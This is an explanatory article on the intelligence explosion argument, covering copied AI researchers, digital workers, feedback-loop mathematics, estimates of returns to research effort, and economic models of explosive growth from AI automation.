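# The intelligence explosion argument from copied AI researchers and digital workers

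## What the argument says and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI systems that do the research leading to their successors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a speed-up that fits years of advances into months or less. The idea goes back to the 1950s and 1960s, when it mainly concerned a single, exceptionally intelligent machine. Much of the discussion today concerns the number of AI systems that could do research. A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, and cannot be copied. An AI system that could do the same job would be a file on a computer, so its owner could run as many copies as the available computers would hold and set all of them to work on better AI.

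### The chain of steps

The argument runs like this:

1. An AI system becomes able to do the work of a human AI researcher.
2. Its developer, having trained it once, runs it in many copies at the same time.
3. The copies do AI research: they think up changes to the methods, write the code, run the experiments and read the results.
4. Their results make AI cheaper to run, or more able, or both.
5. The same chips then hold a larger workforce, or a better one.
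6. That workforce does the next round of research, and the cycle repeats.

Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, which in turn improve the design tools. But people still do much of the work in each round, so better tools speed up only part of it. In AI research, the share of work left to people might shrink to nothing. Full automation of AI research means that AI can do every task in AI research and development that a human could do remotely. From that point on, any improvement in AI improves the whole research workforce at once.

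*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an essay from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a worked example. In each of the past five years, better algorithms have more than tripled the number of AI models that a given set of chips can run. Suppose 10 million AI workers start on AI research and make three years of such progress in one. The number of workers the same chips can run would triple three times, to about 270 million, and the workers would also be smarter than the original ones. The three-years-in-one figure is an estimate by Tom Davidson of Forethought, an Oxford research institute that studies the impact of AI. Whether anything like this would happen is disputed.

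### Training, inference and copies

The second step depends on an unusual feature of how companies make AI. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a huge set of numbers. Training sets those numbers. The developer's software feeds the model text and practice problems and repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the output is good. Inference is running the finished model. A model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word, and each token takes some computing power to process. When a model works on a research problem, it writes its reasoning, code and commands as tokens, so the number of tokens is a convenient but crude measure of how much work it has done.

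Training an advanced AI model costs far more than running one copy of it. *Train once, deploy many*, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reports that developers commonly train their most advanced models on tens of thousands of GPUs, the specialised chips that AI runs on, while a single running copy needs only a few dozen. A training run can last three months or more, but the developer pays for it only once. Copying the model's file costs almost nothing, so the only significant cost of an extra copy is the chips and electricity needed to run it. Training costs recur for every new human worker. Epoch AI points out that a company can therefore justify spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one person.

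Once training ends, the chips used for it can run copies of the trained model. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, estimated that they could run "millions" of copies. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* discusses this estimate and shows that the number depends heavily on how much computing power each copy uses. If a model needs 100 times as much inference to do its job well, because it has to reason at much greater length, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the governance research institute GovAI, adds that the best systems could in that case use many orders of magnitude more computing power than less capable ones, which would make the first human-level AI expensive.

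The number of copies is an imprecise measure of how much work AI can do, because one running instance can handle many requests at once and a copy may work much faster than a person. Counting digital workers makes more sense. A digital worker is the amount of running AI that does as much work in a day as one human, on the tasks AI can do. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* starts with the number of tokens that OpenAI's GPT-5 generates in a day, around 19 trillion, and converts them into workers using the number of tokens equivalent to one person's working day.

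### More copies, faster copies, better copies

The classic statement of the argument, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by the statistician I. J. Good, does not rely on copies. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century.

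Good's passage describes a better machine but doesn't consider many machines working at once. His explosion begins with a machine more intelligent than any human, while the argument from copies can begin with one only as capable as a human researcher, provided there are enough computers to run it on. Good also says that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, without addressing the possibility that a feedback loop can continue forever without speeding up.

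*The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines is more intelligent than the last, from a speed explosion, in which each generation thinks faster. Chalmers illustrates the speed explosion with an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time. If the designers are themselves programs running on these computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. If physics allowed, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. A footnote also mentions a "population explosion", a rapidly growing population of artificial AI researchers, which is the closest of the three to the argument as people make it now. Chalmers credits the discussion of it to the computer scientist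 Ray Solomonoff in 1985.

Each of these three can occur without the others. A company might run a million copies of an AI that thinks like an average engineer. Or its copies might be no smarter than their human colleagues but think sixty times as fast, so that a minute for us would be like an hour for them, as 80,000 Hours puts it. Copies might also pool what they learn, which human researchers can do only slowly, by talking and writing.

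The same distinction applies to what the research produces. An efficiency improvement lets AI do the same tasks with less computing power, so more copies can run. A capability improvement lets it do tasks better, or do tasks that earlier systems could not do at all. Both raise software quality, meaning how much AI capability or AI work a fixed stock of chips yields with current algorithms, data and methods. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to trade one off against the other. Even a vast number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius, so a count of digital workers can leave out the most valuable part of an improvement.

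### When a feedback loop accelerates

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives the clearest account of what Good skips over when he writes "unquestionably". Suppose a system with 200 units of input yields 20 units of output, and a tenth of that output, 2 units, goes back in as input. The input grows by 1%. If output has doubled to 40 by the time input reaches 400, then 4 units go back in and growth is still 1%. The input compounds at a steady rate, like money in a savings account, and does not explode.

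If output rose to 80 when input reached 400, 8 units would go back in and input would grow by 2%. At 800 units of input and 320 of output, growth would be 4%. Each doubling of input would take less time than the one before, even though it adds twice as many units. If output rose only to 30 when input reached 400, growth would fall to 0.75%, so the loop would still feed itself but would slow down.

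The argument therefore depends on whether doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. For AI research with a fixed stock of chips, the input is research effort and the output is better software. Economists measure this with a number called the returns to research effort, which must be above 1 for the output to more than double.

Human population growth shows that accelerating loops exist. By Forethought's rounded figures, the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. With more people to farm and to find better ways of farming, the food supply more than kept up. Such acceleration always ends, because the system eventually nears some physical limit, returns fall, and the growth curve flattens into an S. An explosion in this sense is the accelerating stretch of that curve, and how long it lasts and how high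 it reaches are separate questions from whether it starts.

### Better software, better chips, more chips

AI workers could improve AI through three feedback loops. In the software loop, they find better training algorithms, better data and better ways to use a model after training. In the chip technology loop, they design better chips by doing the research that firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML do now. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and the factories and machines needed to make them. The same reasoning extends to power plants, robots and physical production in general.

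The software loop has the shortest generation time, which is the time from one AI system to the successor it helped to build. A developer can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas new hardware typically requires years of manufacturing and construction. 80,000 Hours describes a software-led take-off as taking 3 to 12 months and one led by chips and robots as taking 5 to 20 years. For that reason, much of the debate concerns a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software alone, while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed.

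Forethought considered the software loop the fastest of the three but the least likely to accelerate by itself. Assuming nobody decides to slow things down, it put the chance at about 50% for the software loop, 65% for the chip technology loop and 80% for the chip production loop. These are judgement calls from what Forethought calls a rough research note, but the order makes sense. In the chip production loop, twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots, so any improvement in their design makes the loop accelerate. The software loop is less certain because doubling the number of researchers may not double the number of improvements they find.

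A developer can also use extra chips both to run more copies and to train a better model. Epoch AI writes output as proportional to *I* × *T*<sup>*c*</sup>, where *I* is the computing power for inference, *T* is the computing power for training, and *c* measures how far extra training can substitute for inference. It roughly estimates that *c* is about 1, so doubling both kinds of computing power would quadruple output, though it expects the relation to break down eventually. An economy of AI workers could increase output faster than inputs through both innovation and copying its workers, while a human economy can do so only through innovation.

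### What the argument assumes

For copied AI researchers to set off an explosion, six things have to be true:

1. Inference is cheap enough that the available chips can run a very large number of human-level AI researchers.
2. The copies' work adds up, so that a million of them make discoveries much faster than a thousand would.
3. Each round of improvements enlarges or betters the workforce by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next round.
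4. The copies have enough computing power to test their ideas, and neither the experiments nor the long training runs of new models hold the pace down.
5. No task that AI cannot do blocks the rest of the work.
6. AI keeps improving quickly after it has matched human researchers, when people can no longer show it how to do better.

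## The case for an explosion in AI research

People who expect an explosion have argued for it in different ways. Good based his argument on a single brilliant machine. The first detailed argument involving copies of AIs came twenty years later and focused on falling hardware prices. The current argument is mostly about software and relies on an equation economists use to explain long-run growth.

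### Ten thousand duplicates

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a machine that could solve problems about as well as a person in a few fields, especially computer science. As with today's models, only the first would be expensive to train, because its builders could copy the contents of its memory into the next. Solomonoff believed that progress in computer science came from at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers. Ten thousand copies of the machine would therefore have about as much capacity as the whole field, and he expected building them to take little more than ten years.

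He then worked out what the duplicates would do to the price of computing, which at the time halved roughly every four years. He assumed that the price falls faster when more computer scientists are at work, whether human or artificial. Once the artificial community is as large as the human one, the price halves in two years instead of four. The same budget then buys more artificial scientists, and the next halving comes sooner still. His two equations are:

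d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = 0.173*c*

Here *c* is the size of the computer science community, which starts at 1, and *x* is computing power per dollar. *R* is yearly spending on artificial scientists, measured as the share of the human community it would match at starting prices. In the first equation, the community grows as fast as the budget can buy machines. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community, and the constant 0.173 makes the price of computing halve every four years when *c* is 1.

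With any steady budget, however small, *c* reaches infinity in a finite time. This takes about 11 years when *R* is 0.1 and 21.5 years when *R* is 0.01, so a budget ten times smaller less than doubles the time. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down before that point. He predicted only that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. Based on his guesses about hardware prices, that period would begin around 2025.

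The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a minimal version of the argument in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge, *W*, multiplies the speed of computers, *V*, so that *V* = e<sup>*W*</sup>. If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a constant rate, computer speed grows exponentially, as it did for decades under Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, then d*W*/d*t* = *V*. The solution is *V* = 1/(1 − *t*), which goes to infinity as *t* approaches 1.

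This turned out not to depend on the exact form of his equations. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked at any quantity *x* that grows at the rate *x*<sup>*p*</sup>. If *p* is 1, growth is exponential and goes on forever. If *p* is even slightly above 1, *x* reaches infinity in a finite time. With an exponent of 1.1, this takes only ten times as long as with an exponent of 2.

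In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) credits Solomonoff and Moravec with the important step of letting the amount of AI research labour grow with the efficiency of the computing behind it. Recent models do the same. But Solomonoff and Moravec left out that improvements get harder to find. Moore's law, for example, has needed more and more researchers to keep it going. An equation that omits this effect produces an explosion for almost any inputs.

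### Faster thinkers or more of them

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further an AI improves by putting its improved abilities into AI research. He compared this to a nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. The reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies out if it leads to fewer than one. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, the average was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky cautioned that uranium is not intelligent and that the comparison only illustrates the threshold.

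Yudkowsky then considered several ways of reinvesting, including speed and numbers. Faster thinking is valuable because discoveries build on one another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, however many engineers were available. A computer can run a very long chain of steps in a day, while a human neuron fires only about a hundred times a second. Chalmers had taken his example of a speed explosion from Yudkowsky's earlier work, but Yudkowsky no longer expected Moore's law to play much of a role. Chips had gained little speed on step-by-step work since 2004, and factories for new ones take a long time to build. He expected most of the gains to come from better algorithms and from spreading onto existing hardware.

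He thought human science scales "ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists, and that an extra decade is worth far more than extra staff. But he blamed most of this on people and their institutions. Every scientist needs years of schooling, which mostly repeats the schooling of others. Scientists communicate through speech and writing, work only part of the day, and lose good ideas to bureaucracy. An AI project could avoid much of this by copying its best researchers, which he described as "Xeroxing another copy of Einstein".

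Yudkowsky's example was a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, and a "World Team" of over 50,000 people on the internet. About 5,000 of them voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky argued that a team of AIs could have copied chess skill from one member to the others. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions during the game, which he said weakens the evidence considerably.

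Yudkowsky admitted that the sociology of science was not his field. His evidence also fits the possibility that science is slow to respond to extra people because the important discoveries have to come one after another. In that case, AI researchers would face the same limit, and copying the best of them would help much less than he hoped.

### Why AI research might come first

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to language models and the chips that companies were already buying. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he expected that by about 2027 the available chips could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, and soon run them at ten or more times human speed. When he wrote, a leading AI company had a few hundred researchers and engineers. A developer would only have to teach one AI researcher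 how the company works and could then copy it. The copies could also read every paper in the field.

Aschenbrenner expected a million times more research effort to make algorithmic progress only about ten times faster, so that a decade of progress would take a year or less. He estimated that better algorithms were making AI about three times as efficient every year, or at least 100,000 times as efficient over a decade. He compared this gain to the jump from GPT-2, a 2019 model that he rated at the level of a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he rated at the level of a smart high-school student. The next jump of that size would start from AI that was already as good as an expert researcher.

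Aschenbrenner also argued that the loop could start even if robots still worked badly, because AI would only have to automate AI research, which people do on computers. He noted that some of the biggest advances of the previous decade were very simple, such as adding a layer's input back to its output, or correcting a mistake in earlier work on how to scale up models. However, an idea that takes one line of code may still have been very hard to find, which weakens his point.

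Chan and colleagues give four reasons to expect the automation of AI research before that of most other work:

- It is mainly digital.
- It has many clear measures of success.
- Automating it would give a company a large competitive advantage.
- AI companies have better data on their own work than anyone else, and they understand it better.

The second reason, quick feedback, matters most for how developers train current models. In mathematics and coding, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that pass an automatic check. AI research allows something similar, since an AI agent can change a training method, run it and measure whether the model learns faster. In biology, getting equivalent feedback may require a slow and expensive experiment. The parts of AI research with no quick check, such as deciding which question is worth a year's work, do not benefit in the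 same way.

To estimate timing, Chan and colleagues extrapolate time horizons, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Time horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024. If this continued, by mid-2028 AI systems could complete projects that take a human expert several months. Chan and colleagues also refer readers to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. Chan and colleagues call such extrapolations tentative, and note that good benchmark results may not lead to real productivity. Completing well-specified projects is also only part of a researcher's job.

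### Papers and doublings

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use an imaginary AI researcher to show what could happen if AI takes over all of the research. The researcher writes one paper a month, and the number of chips stays fixed. After two papers, AI is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two such researchers.

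In one version, the second doubling of efficiency takes six papers. The two researchers need three months to write them, compared with two months for the first doubling. The third doubling takes eighteen papers, and the four researchers now at work need four and a half months. Progress keeps slowing even though the number of researchers keeps growing, which people in the field call a "fizzle".

In the other version, the second doubling takes only three papers, one and a half times as many as the first. Two researchers finish these in a month and a half. If each later doubling also needs one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings keep getting faster, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Improvements get harder to find in both versions, but the doublings speed up only if each needs less than twice as much work as the one before, because the workforce has doubled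 in the meantime.

### The loop as an equation

Economists have a general form of this argument. Ord traces it to Charles Jones, who in 1995 tried to explain how technology could keep improving exponentially even if ideas get harder to find. Jones suggested that technology had allowed the population to grow, so more and more people could look for ideas. With a constant population, growth would slow down. The population of AI researchers, by contrast, depends on chips and software, and better software can enlarge it within months.

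The version that Chan and colleagues use starts from this equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1−β</sup> × *E*<sup>λ</sup>

*A* is software quality, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is rising. *E* is effective research labour, meaning all the research work that humans and AI do, counted in human-researcher equivalents. The duplication exponent, λ (lambda), measures how much the pace of discovery rises when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, because researchers repeat each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

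The difficulty exponent, β (beta), measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find as software quality rises. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the percentage rate of growth:

growth rate of *A* = *E*<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>β</sup>

If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate. Growth stays steady only if the number of researchers keeps rising.

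After full automation, with a fixed stock of chips, research effort is *E* = *kA*, where *A* is software quality and the constant *k* converts it into researcher equivalents. This is straightforward if every improvement makes AI more efficient, because when AI needs half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. It is more doubtful if the improvements go into training a more capable model. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that a researcher's value rises in exact proportion to *A*, which they admit is questionable. Before full automation, *E* also includes human labour, which does not grow when software improves, so the feedback is weaker.

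Replacing *E* with *kA* gives:

growth rate of *A* = *k*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>

Since *k*<sup>λ</sup> is constant, the growth rate changes only through *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. If λ is larger than β, this term grows as software quality rises, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, the term shrinks and progress slows. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. The returns to research effort, *r*, are λ divided by β, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1.

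In an invented example, software quality takes 12 months to double just after full automation. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ−β</sup>. If λ−β is 0.5, the first doubling makes growth 1.41 times as fast, so the second takes 8.5 months. The table shows how many months each of the first five doublings takes for three values of λ−β.

| λ−β | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total |
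|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 34 |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| −0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 | 48 | 135 |

If the first row continued forever, software quality would reach infinity after 41 months. This is the infinity that Moravec found, with an exponent of 1.5. Ord is not sure anyone in the field believes this will happen. Before then, software would approach the limit of what the chips can do, and *r* would fall below 1.

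The value of *r* alone does not determine how fast progress accelerates. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, then *r* is 2 and the second doubling takes 8.5 months, as in the first row. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, *r* is still 2, but the second doubling takes 10 months. Ord uses *r* for the whole exponent 1+λ−β, which is a different quantity but is above 1 in exactly the same cases. From here on, *r* always means λ/β.

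Researchers can estimate *r* from past data, before AI does any research. When the number of human researchers grows at a steady rate, software quality in the equation eventually grows *r* times as fast. So *r* is the number of times software quality doubles each time research effort doubles. In Forethought's example, where researchers never get in each other's way, *r* is about 0.63 in the version that fizzles and 1.71 in the one that explodes.

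Aschenbrenner's estimate of a tenfold speed-up from a millionfold increase in research effort implies that λ is only about 0.17. He thought tenfold was conservative, and he attributed the gap between effort and speed-up to the limited number of chips for experiments, which the equation leaves out. But if λ were that low, β would have to be even lower for progress to keep accelerating. Otherwise, a huge initial workforce could cause a large jump in the pace of research without starting an explosion.

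### A "labour explosion"

If *A* measures efficiency, the process ends with many more AI researchers, but they are no more intelligent than the ones at the beginning. Ord therefore says that such a model does not really describe an intelligence explosion and that "labour explosion" would be a more precise name.

He thinks the model may still be useful as a rough lower bound. It leaves out the option of having the AI workforce also work, at every stage, on making AI more intelligent. The best strategy would presumably combine the two, and the extra option could only help, so the model should underestimate what is possible.

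It would be a lower bound only if the rest of the model were right, though. If a shortage of chips for experiments slowed research, progress could easily be slower than the equation predicts. Ord also points out that even unlimited efficiency might not produce AI that is good at everything. Much recent progress came from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance could level off where there is no such check.

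Modelling an explosion of intelligence itself would require a scale for measuring intelligence, and there is no agreed scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly constant rate on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for chess players, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a player of fixed strength. A claim that AI progress is accelerating can therefore depend on the choice of scale. Counting researcher equivalents avoids some of this difficulty, but only for AI whose work resembles that of human researchers.

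### How strongly proponents believe it

Aschenbrenner, the most confident of the recent writers, argues in Situational Awareness that none of the obvious obstacles is enough to stop a rapid acceleration. He thinks it would be a strange coincidence if the larger workforce only made up for ideas getting harder to find and kept progress at its current speed, because the workforce would grow by a factor of about a million, far more than the growth that has sustained progress in the past. He considers the shortage of chips for experiments the most important obstacle, but argues that AI researchers would use the same chips at least ten times as well by avoiding bugs, testing ideas on small models and predicting which experiments are worth running. He thinks the last tasks that AI cannot do might delay the acceleration by a couple of years.

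He also passes on an objection from his friend James Bradbury, which he calls perhaps the most compelling version of the worry about chips. Tens of thousands of academics already do machine learning research. If extra research effort sped up progress so much, they should be contributing more to progress at the leading companies than they do.

Forethought is more cautious. Eth and Davidson think it is "at least decently likely" that software would improve faster and faster on a fixed number of chips if AI could do all AI research and people did not intervene, but they say nobody can be confident either way. They believe returns to research effort have probably been above 1, but that a fixed number of chips might push them below 1. They think long training runs are more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent one.

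They also warn that progress could be dramatic even in a fizzle. If software takes one month to double when full automation arrives, and *r* is only 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Five doublings would still happen in less than a year, improving software about thirtyfold. By their rough estimate, that is similar to the total yearly progress of leading AI systems when they were writing, including gains from more and better chips. The systems improving this fast would already be able to do everything an AI researcher does. An *r* slightly below 1 might therefore still leave little time to prepare.

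In September 2026, a much wider group took up the argument in a paper by Chan and colleagues. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as the economist Anton Korinek and the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic also signed. Both work at companies that are trying to automate AI research, so they know the work first-hand and have a stake in how people see it.

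The group expects AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. If AI does automate all of it, the automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, even at the current rate of efficiency improvements. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Chan and colleagues also argue that progress would probably slow dramatically if today's AI researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. This makes it plausible that research labour matters, since a tenth of the staff would leave many chips unused. It gives less support to the idea that adding researchers would speed progress dramatically, because a workforce a million times larger might spend most of its time waiting for chips.

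They conclude that there is "a coherent pathway" to a software intelligence explosion and that the existing evidence is consistent with it. They take the available estimates of *r* as a sign that diminishing returns would not prevent one, but stress how uncertain these estimates are. They call the evidence on computing power mixed, and say they have no direct evidence on whether slow processes such as training runs would slow research down. They judge that AI's productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion, although the newest systems were probably getting close.

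## The case for an explosion in the whole economy

AI research is only a small part of the economy. If AI could do everyone else's work too, a larger feedback loop might start. AI workers would produce goods and services, their owners would spend part of the income on more chips, and the chips would run more AI workers. Economists have studied this possibility for decades, and in most of their standard models growth explodes if AI can replace human labour completely. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines growth as explosive when the world's yearly output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%, which is about ten times the usual growth rate in rich countries.

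### Labour that investment can multiply

Output depends on labour and on capital, which includes machines, buildings and computers. A country can add to its capital every year by investing part of what it produces, so economists call capital an accumulable input. It can't add to its workers in the same way, because no amount of investment doubles a human population in a year. As machines pile up, there are fewer people to work with each one, so each new machine adds less to output than the last. If a chip running AI could do everything a worker does, labour would become accumulable too.

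Suppose an economy has $1,000 billion of capital, produces $500 billion a year and reinvests a fifth of that output. If none of the capital wears out, it grows by 10% in the first year. The table shows how fast capital grows in later years, depending on who does the work. In the last column, some of the AI workers do research, and each doubling of the workforce makes the whole economy 25% more productive.

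| Capital ($ billion) | Fixed human workforce | AI workers, no new technology | AI workers and new technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 6.2% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 4,000 | 3.8% | 10% | 15.6% |
| 8,000 | 2.3% | 10% | 19.5% |

With a fixed human workforce, doubling capital raises output by only about 23%, so growth slows. With AI workers, doubling capital also doubles the workforce, so output doubles and growth holds steady. If AI also improves technology, each doubling of capital multiplies output by 2.5, so the next doubling comes sooner.

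The 25% comes from an estimate, cited by Erdil and Besiroglu, that the returns to research effort, *r*, are about 0.32 for technology in the US economy as a whole. At that value, doubling research effort eventually makes the economy about 25% more productive. The table applies this gain immediately, so real growth would accelerate more slowly than the table shows.

An *r* of 0.32 would be far too low for a software intelligence explosion, which needs an *r* above 1 because the number of chips stays fixed. In the whole economy, investment can also multiply the chips and machines. Doubling everything that investment can multiply, with technology unchanged, raises output by a factor of 2<sup>*b*</sup>. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth accelerates if *r* + *b* is above 1. A second copy of every factory, chip and worker should produce as much as the first, which would make *b* equal to 1,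 so any positive *r* would be enough. Land and other inputs that can't be multiplied might make *b* lower. With an *r* of 0.32, growth would still accelerate as long as *b* stayed above 0.68.

Growth could also be explosive without any new technology, if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed, as a best guess, that the human brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second. At 2023 chip prices, a computer that powerful would cost about $15,000. If that computer could run an AI worker as productive as the average American, an economy that saved about 20% of its output, as many Western countries have in the past, could grow by more than 30% a year. But the result depends heavily on the guess about the brain. If an AI worker cost $150,000, the economy in this model would have to save everything it produced.

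### From more people to more machines

The idea that growth can enlarge the workforce and so speed itself up is older than the debate about AI. Michael Kremer's 1993 work on population and technology described such a loop during the long period when technology limited how many people the world could feed. In his account, more people had more ideas, which improved technology, and better technology fed more people, so both grew faster and faster. The human population doubling times in Forethought's example of an accelerating loop fit this account.

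It also offers an explanation for why the acceleration stopped. Once people in richer countries began to have fewer children, extra output no longer led to extra people. Erdil and Besiroglu note that the world's economic growth rate stopped rising in the mid-twentieth century as population growth slowed in these countries. With AI workers, extra output could again produce extra workers. But the historical evidence is weaker than it looks, because data on the distant past are poor and some economists think institutions mattered more than the number of people.

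Robin Hanson put machines into a standard growth model in 2001. In the model, AI is expensive at first and does only the jobs in which it has the greatest advantage over people. As computers get cheaper, it takes over most other jobs, and growth rises from 4.3% a year to about 40%, the rate of improvement he assumed for computing.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones instead treated AI as the latest form of automation, which takes over one task after another. In their model, automating research can speed up growth or even send output to infinity. But growth can stay modest even when machines do nearly everything, if the remaining tasks are essential and people get no better at them. Much of the later disagreement among economists is about which outcome to expect.

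Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections and found none decisive. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100 at about even. They warned against high confidence because the argument relies on applying economic models far outside the conditions in which economists have been able to check them.

### Feedback loops that add up

In 2026, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek combined the feedback loops in software, hardware and general production in one model. Their *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes how these sectors affect each other. Better software gets more AI work out of each chip, better hardware gets more computing power out of each dollar, and a richer economy spends more dollars on chips. All three increase the amount of AI labour, which then feeds back into software, hardware and production.

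The software, hardware and chip-spending loops can be explosive together even if none of them would be alone. In an invented example, 1% more AI labour eventually leads to 0.5% better software, 0.3% better hardware and 0.3% more spending on chips. Each loop would die out by itself, because it returns less than the 1% that went in. But AI labour depends on software multiplied by hardware multiplied by spending, so the percentages add up to 1.1%, and each round is larger than the last.

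If AI can do only some of the tasks in a sector, the feedback is weaker. Davidson and his co-authors assume that when AI does a fifth of the tasks, 1% more AI labour has the same effect as 0.2% more labour of every kind. To tell whether growth explodes, they then need to know only labour's share of income, how quickly returns diminish in the technology sectors, and what share of tasks AI does in each sector.

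Using past data for the first two, they find that growth becomes explosive once AI does 13% of the tasks people now do in each sector. At 8%, the long-run growth rate only doubles. Automation matters most in hardware research, where returns have diminished much more slowly than elsewhere. Automating a task there does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods.

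An explosion in this sense can still take many decades if the feedback is only just strong enough. In one rough calculation, output becomes infinite within six years with full automation of software research and a little automation elsewhere, but the calculation leaves out bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues describe their result as a statement about what is possible. Korinek did this work at the University of Virginia and has since joined the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that hopes to automate AI research.

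The 13% threshold depends on an assumption that economists call Cobb–Douglas, under which enough AI work can always make up for a shortage of human work. Under this assumption, a hospital with unlimited diagnoses but a fixed number of nurses could increase its output without limit. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the real economy has bottlenecks of this kind and that the model leaves them out.

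### A century of technology in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would more likely than not bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At that speed, the first moon landing would have come less than four years after the first non-stop flight across the Pacific. Their claim is about technology rather than economic output.

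MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. When they wrote, the cost of running AI at a given level of performance was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run it was growing 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year. This growth makes little difference while AI can do only part of a researcher's job. But they think AI's total research effort will probably match that of humans within two decades. If it then kept growing at close to this rate, it would quickly become far larger than the human contribution.

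Using the same kind of equation as the models of AI research, they estimate that a century of progress in a decade would take a 600-fold increase in research effort, or nearly a doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop getting larger, software does not improve itself, and AI research effort grows only fivefold a year. That still multiplies effort ten-million-fold over the decade, enough for more than three hundred years of progress. The equation already assumes steep diminishing returns, since more than 16,000 times as much effort brings only about three times as much progress.

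The equation treats research as pure thinking, although much of it needs laboratories, prototypes and patients. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, which their conservative scenario still exceeds by a factor of a thousand. But no measurement supports the size of this adjustment, and if some physical work is essential, no amount of extra thinking will replace it. They reply that AI researchers would design much better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations.

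They also argue that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century's worth even if medicine and high-energy physics stood still. That seems a stretch, because a decade with a century of progress in mathematics and no new medicines would look very little like the twentieth century at ten times the speed.

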